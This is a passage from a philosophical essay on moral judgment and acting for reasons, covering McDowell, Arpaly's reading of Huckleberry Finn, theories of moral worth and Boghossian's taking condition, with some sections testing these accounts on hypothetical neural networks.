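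McDowell does not prove the thesis. He thinks it is obvious to anyone free of a prejudice about reason, namely that a person can be consistent only by following a principle somebody could state. To attack this prejudice, he uses an example in which there plainly is a rule.

In Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), a teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1,000, and then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher protests, the pupil insists that he is going on in the same way. His numbers up to 1,000 fit the rule "add 2", but they also fit a rule under which the nth number is 2n up to the 500th place and 4n − 1,000 after that. Endless other rules fit them too, and a longer run of correct answers would still fit endless rules that diverge later.

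It doesn't help if the pupil says "I'm adding 2 each time", since he could say this and still write 1,004 straight after 1,000. Assuming that he has a mechanism in his mind, like clockwork, that will keep producing the right numbers also adds nothing to our grounds for expecting 1,002. We tend to imagine such a mechanism in anyone who understands the instruction, but McDowell points out that our evidence for it is the same finite run of behaviour, which is compatible with the pupil going wrong later.

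The logical point is the same as in underdetermination by training data, where many functions fit the examples given to a neural network. McDowell still thinks we are right to be confident that ordinary people will write 1,002, but he wants to change our idea of what that confidence rests on.

### The right numbers from the wrong source

McDowell adds a variant. On reaching 1,000, the pupil correctly writes 1,002, 1,004, 1,006, but he feels dissociated from what he is doing. The numbers no longer seem to him to continue the same series. It is as if habit has replaced reason in controlling his behaviour.

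McDowell uses this case to show that we expect more of the pupil than correct numbers. A scientist who understood the physical mechanism in the pupil's brain might have excellent evidence that he will not jump from 1,000 to 1,004. But that evidence might not show whether 1,002 will still seem right to him. We confidently expect that it will, and the dissociated pupil does not meet that expectation even though he makes no mistakes.

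In a moral version of the case, a nurse has comforted frightened patients for thirty years. One morning she finds herself saying the right things in the right tone, but the patients' fear no longer strikes her as a reason to say anything. An observer would notice no change. On McDowell's account, she is now closer to the lioness than to the kind person, because the patients' need is no longer her reason for comforting them.

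An absent-minded nurse who comforts a patient while thinking about lunch can say afterwards why the patient needed comfort, and the answer will make sense to her. The dissociated nurse could recite the same answer without finding that it supports what she did. People with depersonalisation, a condition in which they feel cut off from their own thoughts and actions, may say that they feel like robots and still reason perfectly well, so a sense of detachment is not decisive. The important change in McDowell's example is that the next number no longer seems correct to the pupil. If that can happen while the answers stay the same, correct answers alone cannot show that somebody is making a judgment.

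### Forms of life

To explain how ordinary people apply concepts correctly if no formula or mental mechanism guarantees it, McDowell quotes the philosopher Stanley Cavell on language. We learn a word in a few contexts, and others expect us to use it correctly in new ones. Nothing ensures that we will, but we mostly do because we share interests, feelings and a sense of humour, and because we agree about what is outrageous, what counts as a rebuke and what is similar to what. Cavell calls all this the "whirl of organism" and identifies it with Wittgenstein's "forms of life".

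Cavell finds the thought terrifying, and McDowell describes the feeling as vertigo. People escape it by imagining rules as rails laid out in advance, with a mechanism in the mind that keeps us on them. McDowell calls this a consoling myth. Even a mathematical proof, he argues, convinces us only because we share a sense of what counts as doing the same thing again. If mathematics can still be objective, then moral judgment can depend on shared responses without being merely subjective.

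McDowell acknowledges that mathematics has no equivalent of hard moral cases, in which people run out of arguments and can only say "But don't you see?" He thinks such a dispute can have a right answer even though no hidden formula would settle it. Someone can describe the case in a new light, or explain the point of the disputed concept, and this may persuade the other person. Such arguments don't compel agreement as a proof does, but he thinks they are still appeals to reason.

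McDowell explains moral learning in the same way. A child hears what to do in a few cases, with some talk about why, and then goes on to new cases without help. McDowell says that, given a common human nature and shared forms of life, this teaching alters and enriches her sensitivity to similarities between situations. Her achievement would be harder to understand if she had worked out a universal formula, because she would have had to guess it from a few examples, and no adult can state it.

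This removes the guesswork but does not explain how the change happens. Shared human nature helps determine how a child goes on from examples that allow more than one continuation, as inductive bias does for a neural network. The comparison does not show that a network could learn what the child learns, and some philosophers think a machine could not, because it has no form of life.

### Second nature

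In *Mind and World* (1994), McDowell calls the result of such an upbringing "second nature". Schuringa (2022), in *Second Nature, Phronēsis, and Ethical Outlooks*, traces the idea to Aristotle's account of moral education. A child first learns, by doing certain actions repeatedly, that they are good. Gradually she also learns why they are good and comes to want to do them. Practical wisdom, which Aristotle called *phronēsis*, is then second nature to her.

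McDowell wants to show that responsiveness to reasons is a natural part of human life, even though the natural sciences do not describe it. In a 1999 lecture, which Willaschek (2000) published in *Reason and Nature*, he says that people acquire a second nature when they learn a language, and so enter what the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars called the "space of reasons", in which speakers justify what they say.

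Schuringa points out that McDowell uses "second nature" for both practical wisdom and the ethical outlook of a particular culture. Schuringa argues that practical wisdom has no rivals, whereas one culture's outlook can rival another's. The difference matters because a cruel outlook can also become second nature, so the fact that someone's responses come naturally to her doesn't show that she sees situations correctly.

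McDowell thinks we can criticise our moral standards only from within, by using some of them to examine others. Cadilha worries that people would then mostly reproduce the values they grew up with, and that seeing the right reasons would be a matter of luck. McDowell accepts that there may be no argument that would persuade someone who was badly brought up, and that such a person might need something more like a conversion. Cadilha also doubts that reason separates people from other animals as sharply as McDowell suggests, since other primates object to unequal treatment too.

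### Salience in place of a ranking

A virtuous person has many concerns and needs to act on the right one. McDowell has to explain her choice without appealing to rules that rank those concerns.

McDowell imagines someone who misses a pleasant party to talk to a friend in trouble. She cares about her friends and notices that this one needs comforting. These two facts explain what she does, but they would explain it equally well if she thought she ought to be somewhere else. Wallace (1991), in *Virtue, Reason, and Principle*, makes a similar point with a driver who stops to help a stranger push his car out of a snow bank. Stopping is kind if she is on her way home from work, but wrong if she is taking a badly injured friend to hospital, even though the same concern for people in difficulty explains it in both cases.

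McDowell fills the gap with salience. A fact is salient when it stands out as the one in the situation that matters for what to do. He divides the explanation of a virtuous action into two stages. First, the person's whole conception of how to live, together with all the facts that might matter, leads her to see one fact as salient. In Wallace's second case, the salient fact should be the friend's injury. Second, that fact engages a particular concern, and she acts. We understand her fully only if we can share her view of what stands out, or at least see how someone could have it.

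Many philosophers would object that merely seeing a fact cannot move anyone to act. David Hume held that reason needs desire to do this, and his followers would say that what McDowell calls seeing a requirement is ordinary awareness combined with a desire. McDowell asks them to say which desire it is. Concern for one's friends does not by itself explain why the friend's trouble matters more than anything else that evening. The person's conception of how to live would explain this, and McDowell agrees that it resembles a desire. But if that conception is uncodifiable, we can describe it only by referring to how she sees particular cases, so we cannot separate it from her seeing.

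Wallace finds this unconvincing because a desire could be the source of her motivation even if outsiders found it hard to understand or describe. McDowell's reply shows that a list of separate desires and neutral facts would leave out how she fits them together, but not that desire plays no independent part. For moral judgment, we need only the first of his two stages, since someone can see what matters in a situation and fail to act on it.

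### Principles and connoisseurs

Wallace also thinks that McDowell attacks a caricature of moral principles. Kant's main principle tells people to act only on policies that they could will everyone to follow. Nobody can apply it mechanically, because it takes judgment to identify the policy behind an action, and imagination to work out what would be helpful in a given culture. Such principles might also only limit how people pursue their aims, rather than describe a whole good life, and McDowell gives no reason to think that general principles could not state those limits.

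This criticism of McDowell's case against principles is fair, but it leaves his account of judgment largely intact. If Kant's principle is useless to someone who cannot tell what would be helpful, she needs a sensitivity to particular cases whether or not she has the principle. The remaining disagreement is about whether a general principle also governs her reasoning.

Wallace prefers to compare the virtuous person to a connoisseur of wine, who has no general formula for good wine but can say what is good about each bottle. The alternative is that she simply sees the right answer and cannot defend it. Wallace resists this because we expect the driver to be able to explain why she should stop at the snow bank on her way home to watch the news but not on her way to hospital.

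The comparison between virtue and connoisseurship has its own problems. Connoisseurship looks rational only if connoisseurs mostly agree, but thoughtful people today disagree widely about morality. McDowell could restrict his account to communities whose members agree. But then virtue might seem a refined taste with no authority over outsiders, who could ignore it as they ignore twelve-tone music. Wallace doesn't think either problem is decisive, but concludes that it is too early to give up on principles.

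### Does skilled action involve reasons?

Hubert Dreyfus, who wrote about skill and everyday experience, made the opposite criticism, that McDowell put too much reason into good conduct. He first objected that McDowell's practical wisdom involved general concepts, but withdrew this objection when McDowell explained that the concepts could be specific to a situation. Cheng observes in *Self, Action, and Passivity* that Dreyfus then turned from criticizing detached rule-following to criticizing the idea that a self is present in all action. The two still had much in common. *McDowell and Dreyfus on unreflective action* (2010) finds that both stress bodily skill and the ability to tell what a particular situation calls for.

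Dreyfus (2007), in *Response to McDowell*, argues that people at their most skilful use no concepts and have no sense of themselves as acting. A person leaving a room shapes her hand to the door handle without seeing it as a door handle. A chess grandmaster told him that, under extreme time pressure, he sometimes finds his arm making a move before he has taken in the position. Paying attention usually makes such performances worse. Dreyfus accepts that these people can think about what they are doing, but says it is a mistake to infer that this capacity is operating when they are not using it. He had already applied the view to ethics in a 2005 article, using the example of helping a blind person across the street without deliberating.

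According to a review of *Mind, Reason, and Being-in-the-World*, a collection of essays on the debate, McDowell calls experience conceptual because people can use what they experience in judgment and reasoning. Someone who sees a shade of colour she has no name for can still remember it and think about it later. McDowell does not claim that a silent commentary accompanies every action. *Two Forms of Deliberation*, which sides with him, argues that Dreyfus's critics also have a point about responsibility: if helping the blind person has nothing to do with reasons, it is hard to see how anyone could be answerable for helping or for failing to help.

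Nagase develops McDowell's idea that people can perceive reasons as reasons, and shifts attention from the moment of action to how people acquire and improve their abilities. An expert radiologist can spot a lesion on an X-ray in under 200 milliseconds, which is too fast for a voluntary eye movement. She learned this partly by studying anatomy and understanding why fluid in the lungs looks white. Nagase calls a capacity "systematically rational" if its owner can improve it by actively using the connections between features of the situation. This rationality comes in degrees, and even bees have some of it. They combine cues from the sun and gravity to navigate outside the hive, but they cannot connect this skill with their ability to navigate by smell inside it.

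Nagase's proposal shows that fast, unreflective responses can still depend on reasoning. But someone who learned intelligently may no longer be responding to reasons. McDowell's dissociated pupil also learned arithmetic properly, yet he came to answer from habit. The radiologist differs from him if she still sees the white patch as a reason for the diagnosis, and she could confirm this by explaining the reason if a colleague asked.

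### Two accounts of one driver

Suppose the driver on her way to the station stops for the injured stranger. Fischer and Ravizza would decide whether she is responsive to reasons by asking how the same process would have operated in other cases, such as if an ambulance had already arrived. McDowell would ask what she saw on this occasion, and whether the stranger's need was her reason for stopping. He would expect her to respond well in other cases too, because she would see them correctly.

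The two accounts can therefore lead to different verdicts. If the driver stops only after a struggle with her wish to keep her promise, she can still be as receptive and reactive to reasons as Fischer and Ravizza require, but McDowell would call her continent rather than virtuous. If she stops out of a habit that has taken the place of her reason, he would deny that she acted from kindness, even if the habit also led her to do the right thing in other cases. Fischer and Ravizza would agree only if recognising a reason takes more than tracking it, and they do not say whether it does.

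Their account is easier to apply than McDowell's, because an observer can vary the details of the story and ask her what she would do. On McDowell's account, the observer has to understand how she saw the situation on the road. If he has never learned to see an injured stranger as a reason to stop, he can't learn the rule from her answers, however many he collects.

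## Acting for the right reasons without thinking of them as reasons

McDowell's kind person sees her colleague's distress as calling for something. Other philosophers think that people can act for the right reasons without any such thought, even while believing that they are doing wrong. Their theories are about moral worth, the credit an agent deserves for a right action. They also bear on moral judgment, because they contain the most developed case that a person can respond to a reason just by tracking it.

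### Huckleberry Finn on the raft

The usual example comes from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884). Huck, a white boy from Missouri, is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. As they near the place where Jim will be legally free, Huck's conscience begins to trouble him. Everyone he knows regards slaves as property, and he has never questioned this, so he believes he is helping to rob Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who has done him no harm. He resolves to turn Jim in and sets off for the shore in a canoe. Jim calls after him, saying that Huck is his only friend. When two men hunting for runaways ask whether the man on the raft is black or white, Huck tries to tell the truth, finds he can't, and says "white". Afterwards he despises himself for his weakness.

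Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, treats the episode as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality, which sympathy wins. He uses "sympathy" to mean fellow-feeling, such as pity for someone's loneliness. It may lead a person to help, or to think that she ought to help, but it is not itself a judgment about what to do. Bennett points out that all of Huck's reasons are on the side of conscience. Huck considers what he owes Miss Watson, and he is shocked that Jim might steal his own children from a man Huck has never met. He has no comparable reasons for helping Jim, and just feels sick and paddles more slowly.

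Nomy Arpaly, in *Moral Worth* (2002), agrees that Huck thinks he is doing wrong, but suggests that he may still have been responding to reasons. If he had spared Jim through some primitive mechanism, like the one that makes people favour animals with big eyes, he would deserve no credit. On her preferred reading, Huck spends weeks noticing that Jim shares his language, his knowledge and his superstitions. He comes to see Jim as a person like himself, though he never puts this into words, and once surprises himself by apologising to Jim. His reluctance to betray Jim comes largely from this perception. Helping Jim is right because Jim is a person, so Huck acts for the reason that makes his action right, without knowing that it is a reason or that he is acting on it.

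Arpaly uses the term "inverse akrasia" for doing the right thing against one's own best judgment. She thinks we all know milder cases, such as the student who waves a copy of *Atlas Shrugged*, preaches selfishness and then loses sleep helping his classmates. We usually regard him as a good person who is bad at abstract thought.

### The coincidence thesis

In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Markovits (2010) uses this idea to define moral worth: an action has moral worth if and only if the considerations on which the agent acts for their own sake coincide with the reasons that morally justify the action. Kant's shopkeeper acts only for profit, but the reasons that justify his honesty include the fact that the money belongs to the customer, so his honesty has no moral worth. On Arpaly's reading, Huck is motivated by Jim's personhood, which is also among the reasons that make his action right.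 Markovits also allows moral worth to come in degrees, according to how far the motivating and justifying reasons coincide.

The definition does not require the agent to want to do what is right, and Arpaly gives an example in which wanting this is not enough. Ron is an extremist who believes that killing is generally permissible but that killing a fellow Jew is wrong. He would like to kill Tamara, who is Jewish, but refrains because he wants to do the right thing. His conclusion is correct and his motive conscientious, but he deserves no praise for sparing her, because her ethnicity has nothing to do with why killing her would be wrong.

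Ron and Huck illustrate two kinds of moral concern. Someone who wants to keep her promises and spare people pain cares about things that are in fact right, whether or not she thinks of them that way. Philosophers call this concern for rightness *de re*. Someone who wants to do the right thing, whatever it turns out to be, cares about rightness as such, or *de dicto*. Huck has only the first concern when he lies to the slave hunters. Ron has the second, but he responds to the wrong facts because his idea of morality is mistaken.

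Arpaly adds that an agent deserves more praise the deeper the concern that led to her action. She imagines Joseph Goebbels letting a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany at the end of a tiring day. Goebbels recorded frequent attacks of compassion for the Nazis' victims, which he regarded as weakness. We can suppose that he lets the acquaintance go for the same reason that Huck helps Jim and, like Huck, acts against his own judgment. But on other days Goebbels easily overcame his compassion, whereas Huck doesn't need to be tired to help Jim. Comparing them requires considering how each would act in other circumstances, as Fischer and Ravizza do, but Arpaly treats those other cases only as evidence of how much the agent cares.

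The coincidence thesis also has implausible results when combined with utilitarianism, as Markovits acknowledges. If a rescue is right only because it produces the most happiness overall, then a woman who pulls a man from a river because he is drowning has not acted for the reason that makes it right. Markovits counts this against utilitarianism, though a convinced utilitarian could as easily count it against the thesis.

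Another difficulty is that moral reasons can have two kinds of strength: how much they can justify and how much they can require. Saving a stranger's life may justify running into a burning house without requiring it, while a small debt may require repayment but could never justify such a risk. But a motive seems to have only one kind of strength, which is how powerfully it moves the agent. If so, motives can match moral reasons in content but not fully in strength.

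### Knowing that the action is right

Paulina Sliwa rejects this approach in *Moral Worth and Moral Knowledge* (2016), arguing that an action has moral worth if and only if a concern to do what is right and the knowledge that the action is right both motivate it. Johnson King's *Trying to Act Rightly* (2018) requires the agent to try to act rightly and succeed. The agent must want to do whatever is right, try to work out what that is, and do what she takes to be right because it is right, but she need not know that her answer is correct.

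Both views deny Huck credit for his action, and two examples show why. *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds* (Tal and Tierney 2023) describes a professor who gives her students generous extensions during a pandemic because she cares about their well-being, though she thinks that university policy makes this wrong. Her concern could easily have led her to act wrongly in other cases. The philosopher Barbara Herman makes the same point with someone who kindly helps a stranger struggling with a heavy painting, not realising that the stranger is an art thief. The objection is that if kindness alone guided both helpers, the professor's action was right only by accident.

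Sliwa's knowledge requirement rightly denies credit to Ron, whose belief that sparing Tamara is right is true but held for a terrible reason, so it is not knowledge. Johnson King's weaker requirement, as stated, seems to give him credit. But knowledge may be too strong a requirement. *Moral Worth in Gettier Cases* describes two people who text moral questions to a wise rabbi. One receives the rabbi's answer, while the other receives the same answer from a thief who has stolen the rabbi's phone and is right by chance. Only the first person gains moral knowledge, but if both act on what they are told, their actions seem equally creditable, which suggests that justified true belief is enough.

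Defenders of the coincidence thesis sometimes reply that wanting to do right as such is a defect. Michael Smith called it a fetish, arguing that good people care directly about their friends, honesty and justice. Johnson King thinks this criticism rests on unfair comparisons. Smith's allies compare an agent who wants to do right but has false beliefs about what is right with one who wants to be fair and knows what fairness is. If both agents had true beliefs, neither motive would look much worse.

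She also doubts that the features that make actions right deserve their special status. An action may be right because it is fair, fair because it shares burdens on reasonable grounds, and reasonable because it gives most to those in greatest need. People can want to be fair and be mistaken about what is fair, just as they can want to do right and be mistaken about what is right. This is a good objection to treating concern for rightness as a vice, but it does not show that such concern is necessary, and Johnson King has since moved towards a middle position. In an interview with the *Recently Published Book Spotlight* of the Blog of the APA (2025), she says that people are fundamentally praiseworthy both for what they care about and for what they try to do about it.

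Even if Arpaly is right that Huck acts for the right reasons, his case is a problem for defining moral judgment as tracking reasons. Huck mistakenly judges that he ought to turn Jim in, and this is a moral judgment even though it fails to track the reasons. His reluctance does track them, but it never becomes a verdict. The coincidence thesis could still help to define judging *well*, if we apply it to verdicts. A verdict would then deserve credit when it rests on the considerations that make it correct.

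### Matching by luck

Both camps agree that an action has no worth if it is right by accident, but they need to say what makes it an accident. Unreliability is at most part of the answer. Arpaly imagines a world in which an invisible hand ensures that pursuing profit always leads to right actions. The shopkeeper would be reliable there, but his honesty would still seem accidental, much as it is an accident when someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal picks a good novel.

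Isserow (2019), in *Moral Worth and Doing the Right Thing by Accident*, finds a conflict between two attractive ideas. One is that praiseworthy actions are never accidentally right. The other is that the worth of an action does not depend on what the agent would have done in other circumstances. Isserow argues that neither side in the debate over moral worth can satisfy both, because philosophers usually understand non-accidentality as involving getting things right in other circumstances too. She concludes that we need to reconsider which kind of non-accidentality matters.

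In *Moral Worth and Accidentally Right Actions*, Allen Coates (2021) defends the coincidence view by appealing to conditional reasons, which are reasons only if a further condition holds. A stranger's struggle with a heavy load might be a reason to help him only if the load is his. Someone who responds to the struggle only on that condition would not help him if she recognised that he was stealing it. This makes the match between motive and reason less fragile, but it requires more of the agent than simple kindness.

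A person can also have a good reason and do the right thing when the connection between the two is only luck. A nurse may care about frightened patients but comfort this one only because her supervisor is watching, so her concern does not explain what she does. Or suppose the driver on her way to the station sees the injured stranger, and the sight shakes her so badly that her foot slips onto the brake. His need causes her to stop, but it is not her reason for stopping.

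### Competence

Errol Lord and Susanne Mantel exclude such cases by holding that acting for a reason is an exercise of competence. The philosopher Ernest Sosa, who explains knowledge in a similar way, describes an archer whose well-aimed arrow is blown off course by one gust and back on course by another. The shot is skilful and hits the target, but the hit does not manifest the archer's skill. Likewise, the slip of the driver's foot does not manifest any competence at helping people.

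According to the review of *The Importance of Being Rational* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Lord thinks that being rational consists in responding correctly to the objective reasons one possesses. On his account, a correct response manifests know-how, so the agent must know how to use a fact as the reason it is. Lord argues in *On the Intellectual Conditions for Responsibility* that she can do this without thinking of the fact as a reason. A good listener can know how to respond to a friend's silence without a theory of what the silence is a reason to do. Similarly, Huck could know how to respond to Jim's personhood and still sincerely deny that he was doing right.

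Mantel divides the competence into three abilities. The agent must be able to represent the relevant fact correctly, to be moved in the way the fact supports, and to carry out the action. The driver whose foot slips exercises only the first. The nurse who comforts a patient to impress her supervisor may have all three, but she does not exercise the second, because the patient's fear is not what moves her.

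The main danger for such accounts is that "competence" may turn out to mean only a reliable disposition, in which case the shopkeeper in the invisible-hand world would be competent at honesty. Lord can answer that the shopkeeper knows how to use facts about profit, and that these are not what makes his conduct right. But this answer relies on the idea of using a fact "as the reason it is", and a critic may suspect that nobody can do that without, in some sense, taking the fact to be a reason.

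### One explanation instead of two

In *Actual Control*, Heering (2020) offers a different account of non-accidental response. He distinguishes "modalism", which requires the action to accompany the reason across a range of possible cases, from his own "explanationism", which requires only the right explanation of the actual case. On his account, two facts are non-accidentally connected if and only if there is a unified explanation of why both obtain. An explanation is unified if it does not break down into separate explanations of each fact.

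Suppose two friends meet at a station. If one came to catch a train and the other to buy a newspaper, we can explain why each was there, but the meeting is a coincidence. If they came because they had arranged to meet, a single explanation covers both arrivals. For Heering, an action is a response to a reason if that reason gives a rational explanation of the action that cannot be split into separate explanations, as it can be for the chance meeting.

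This account could satisfy both of the ideas that Isserow finds in conflict, because it makes the rightness of an action more than a coincidence without requiring good behaviour in other circumstances. It also fits Frankfurt's case of Jones, whose implanted chip changes what he would do in other circumstances but not why he actually cheats. However, the account means that we can no longer test for a response just by varying the circumstances. The results would be evidence about what explains the action, but interference like Black's could make that evidence misleading.

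### The definitions applied to networks A and B

The hypothetical networks A and B both answer "stop" for the cyclist who bleeds heavily from a fall, A because of how badly off he is and B because the description mentions blood. Theories of moral worth are about motives, and we have stipulated that neither network has any. To apply the theories, we must replace "the reason the agent acted on" with "the feature on which the output depends". Anyone who thinks that agents act on a reason only if they take it as a reason will object, but the substitution shows how the definitions differ.

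| Condition on the verdict "stop" | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Coincidence: it rests on what makes stopping right | Met | Not met |
| Knowledge: it comes from concern for rightness and knowledge that stopping is right | Nothing in the description meets it | Nothing in the description meets it |
| Competence: it manifests an ability to use the cyclist's need as the reason it is | Depends on what A does in further cases | Not met |
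| Unified explanation: the cyclist's need explains the verdict as well as its correctness | Met | Disputable |

The competence condition is hard to apply to A because in every training case the stranger is alone and the promise is ordinary. Severe injury gives the driver a reason to stop, but a much weaker one if paramedics are already treating the stranger. If A still output "stop" with paramedics there, it would track the injury, which is usually the reason to stop, without tracking whether it is a reason in this case. That seems to fall short of knowing how to use the injury as the reason it is.

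B raises a problem for the unified explanation. The cyclist's wound is why he needs help, so it explains why "stop" is the correct answer. It also explains why B gives that answer, because the wound is why the description mentions blood, and the mention of blood leads B to answer "stop". B responds to blood, in turn, because blood accompanied need in its training examples. Heering can reply that a shared cause is not enough, since the reason has to explain the response *rationally*. That reply probably excludes B, but we would still need an account of rational explanation that could apply to a network.

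A third network, C, could contain both processes. It uses the blood process whenever a description mentions blood, and otherwise assesses the stranger's condition. C would correctly answer "stop" for the bloodless stroke, which would show that it can respond to need. But when C gave the same answer for the cyclist, that ability would play no part, like the nurse's concern for her patient. A correct answer in one case can therefore show that a network has an ability without showing that the ability produced its answer in another case.

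### What imagined cases can establish

Examples such as Ron's can refute a definition. If wanting to do right and having a true belief about it were sufficient for moral worth, Ron would deserve praise, so anyone who is sure that he does not must reject that definition. The example works even if Ron is invented, but only because its author tells us why he spares Tamara. Observers have to infer a real person's reasons, and Arpaly warns that conduct is a poor guide to concern. A professor who hurries past colleagues in the corridor may value friendship highly but have a tenure decision coming up.

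People also disagree about the cases, and Tal and Tierney report that neither camp finds the other's examples convincing. They quote Susan Wolf's suggestion that our intuitions about praise are weak because undeserved praise usually does no harm, whereas undeserved blame is an injustice. They therefore look at wrong actions, and conclude that an agent's attitude to rightness and her response to the underlying features can both affect how much credit or discredit she deserves. This may well be the right view of moral worth, but it also relies on intuitions, though perhaps firmer ones.

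Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, argues that a careful reading of the novel does not support the lessons Bennett and Arpaly draw from Huck, especially given the final part, where he goes along with Tom Sawyer's needlessly elaborate and humiliating plan to free Jim. Arpaly's definition could still be right, since she says only that Huck is praiseworthy on some reconstructions of his motives. She also claims that such people are common, but a novel can't settle that because the claim is about real people.

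## The demand that reasons be taken as reasons

If acting for a reason requires only tracking it, someone like Huckleberry Finn can act for the right reason while believing that he is doing wrong. But many philosophers hold that a fact becomes a person's reason only when she takes it to be one, and that something that merely responds to the right facts does not judge, however reliable it is. They disagree about what this "taking" is. The most detailed attempts to define it deal with ordinary reasoning about matters of fact, but they apply to moral verdicts too.

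### Laws and the representation of laws

Kant says in the *Groundwork* that everything in nature works according to laws, but only a rational being can act according to its representation of laws, that is, on principles. A falling stone conforms to the law of gravity without having any idea of it, whereas if someone returns a book because borrowers should return things, her idea of that rule is part of why she acts.

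This differs from the contrast Kant draws with his honest merchant. The merchant also acts on a principle he could state, such as "keep one price where trade is brisk", but it is a principle of prudence. Acting from a representation of a law separates agents, who have a will, from things that only fit a pattern, but it does not by itself make an action moral.

Christine Korsgaard, a contemporary Kantian, explains the difference through self-consciousness. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she argues that a person who feels an impulse can step back and ask whether it gives her a reason to act. She cannot answer that question by noting how strong the impulse is. If she acts on the impulse, she does so because she has endorsed it. In later work Korsgaard allows that other animals are intelligent and learn from experience, but she thinks they are not aware of the grounds of their actions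 *as* grounds. A gazelle, for example, runs from a lion because it is afraid, without considering whether the danger warrants running.

People seldom step back like this before they act, but Korsgaard requires only that they be able to. Hilary Kornblith raises a more serious objection in *On Reflection* (2012). Stepping back is another mental process with its own causes, and it may be as automatic and unreliable as the impulse it examines. If a chain of causes from perception to action is not a response to reasons, it is unclear why adding a second chain would help. Korsgaard could reply that the second process differs because it is about whether the impulse is a good reason. But then we need to know what it takes to have a thought about whether something is a good reason.

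### The parrot that says "red"

Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom look for the answer in language. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Sellars argues that a report expresses knowledge only if it is reliable and the speaker knows that it is. Someone who says that a tie is green must know that her saying so, in normal light, is good evidence that it is green.

Brandom imagines a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be more accurate than most people, but iron also responds reliably to its surroundings by rusting when it is wet. According to Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994), a person who says "That's red" commits herself to the thing's being coloured, cannot consistently add that it is green all over, and may have to defend her claim if challenged. Her listeners keep track of what she is committed to and whether she is entitled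 to it. Brandom calls this the game of giving and asking for reasons, and he thinks that only a move in this game can be a judgment. The parrot makes no such move, because it doesn't treat anything as following from its squawk.

A moral version of the parrot would squawk "Cruel!" whenever a man hit a dog. It would not object when he hit a cat, or withdraw the charge if it learned that he was knocking a wasp off the dog's back.

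Brandom holds that people can treat something as a reason before they can say that it is one, and without having a theory of reasons. A bank clerk can go from "I'm off to work" to putting on a tie without ever thinking that bank clerks ought to wear ties. In Brandom's view, words like "if" and "ought" let people state and dispute connections they already relied on.

A drawback of Brandom's view is that it implies creatures without language make no judgments. It also leaves open whether a performer makes judgments if it learns every move in the game of giving and asking for reasons, including the replies to challenges, as a language model might seem to do. Brandom could say that it does if it is proper to hold it to its commitments. A critic will ask what makes this proper if the performance alone does not.

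### Boghossian's taking condition

A woman wakes up and remembers that it rained in the night. She knows that if it rained, the streets are wet, so she concludes that they are wet. In *What is inference*, Boghossian (2012) asks what makes this an inference and not just a series of thoughts.

One belief can cause another without the person inferring the second from the first. Boghossian borrows an example from Alvin Plantinga in which someone sees Aline, drops his coffee as a result, and comes to believe that his shirt is stained. Seeing Aline helped to cause this belief, but he did not infer the stain from her presence. Even a more direct cause is not enough for inference. A habitual depressive might think "I am having so much fun" and immediately think of all the suffering in the world. The first thought directly causes the second, but he does not infer the second from it.

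Boghossian finds the missing element in a remark by the logician Gottlob Frege. Under what he calls the taking condition, a thinker infers only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion and draws the conclusion because of that. The depressive does not take his enjoyment as evidence of suffering, so he does not infer one from the other. The condition also fits the idea that reasoning is something a person does to find out what her beliefs support.

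Boghossian thinks this condition explains two other things. The first is why a mathematician should be troubled to learn that her premises do not guarantee her conclusion, whereas a scientist may need his premises only to make his conclusion likely. They seem to be making different kinds of inference because they take their premises to bear on their conclusions in different ways. The second is why nobody can infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the axioms of arithmetic. The theorem follows from the axioms, but without a proof an ordinary person cannot see the axioms as supporting it.

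The condition applies easily to a moral verdict. The driver on her way to the station thinks, "He is badly hurt and nobody is with him, so I must stop." Without her view that these facts support stopping, she would have only one thought about an injured man and another about stopping, much as McDowell's dissociated pupil has only numbers that no longer seem to him to continue the series. But the condition does not fully define inference. Boghossian acknowledges that the taking must cause the conclusion in the right way, and he does not say what that way is.

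### Lewis Carroll's tortoise

The taking condition faces a problem that Lewis Carroll described in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). Achilles presents an argument about a triangle:

- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: The two sides are equal to each other.

The tortoise accepts A and B but not Z. Achilles therefore asks him to accept C, the claim that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The tortoise accepts C but still won't accept Z. Achilles adds D, the claim that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and the tortoise accepts that too. This can go on forever. If the belief that some premises support a conclusion works as another premise, it never leads anyone to accept the conclusion.

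*Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (Boghossian, 2018) explains two regresses that threaten the condition. The first concerns how a thinker comes to take her premises to support her conclusion. If she infers that they do, this inference requires another taking, and so on. The second concerns how the taking leads her to the conclusion. If she has to infer the conclusion from it, she is in Achilles' position, because each inference requires a further one.

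In his earlier paper, Boghossian tried to avoid the problem by treating inference as following a rule. Suppose someone's rule is to answer every email that needs an answer as soon as it arrives. It seems that to follow the rule, and not just happen to conform to it, she must have it in mind, notice that an email has arrived and conclude that she must answer it. Following a rule would then require an inference, so it could not explain what inference is. We also could not say that she is merely disposed to answer promptly, because the rule is supposed to guide her and explain why she has that disposition. Boghossian concluded that we probably cannot analyse rule-following any further.

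By 2018 Boghossian thought that both regresses had solutions. In basic cases, a thinker has a vivid impression that whenever premises of this form are true, so is the conclusion, and so she does not infer that her premises support her conclusion. A general state can also guide a particular response without any inference. For example, a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to his left does not have to reason before hitting it.

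The tennis player is a good answer to how taking could guide anyone, but the example also supports the other side. If a general intention can lead directly to a stroke, perhaps beliefs about rain can lead to a belief about wet streets with no extra state in between. Boghossian would reply that this makes the woman in boots no different from the depressive. The dispute therefore depends on whether anything besides taking can distinguish them.

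Markos Valaris avoids the regress differently, by holding that a person takes her premises to support her conclusion *in* drawing it, so there is no earlier state to explain. He keeps the idea that everyone who reasons takes their premises to support their conclusion, but gives up the claim that they draw the conclusion *because* of this.

### Children and animals

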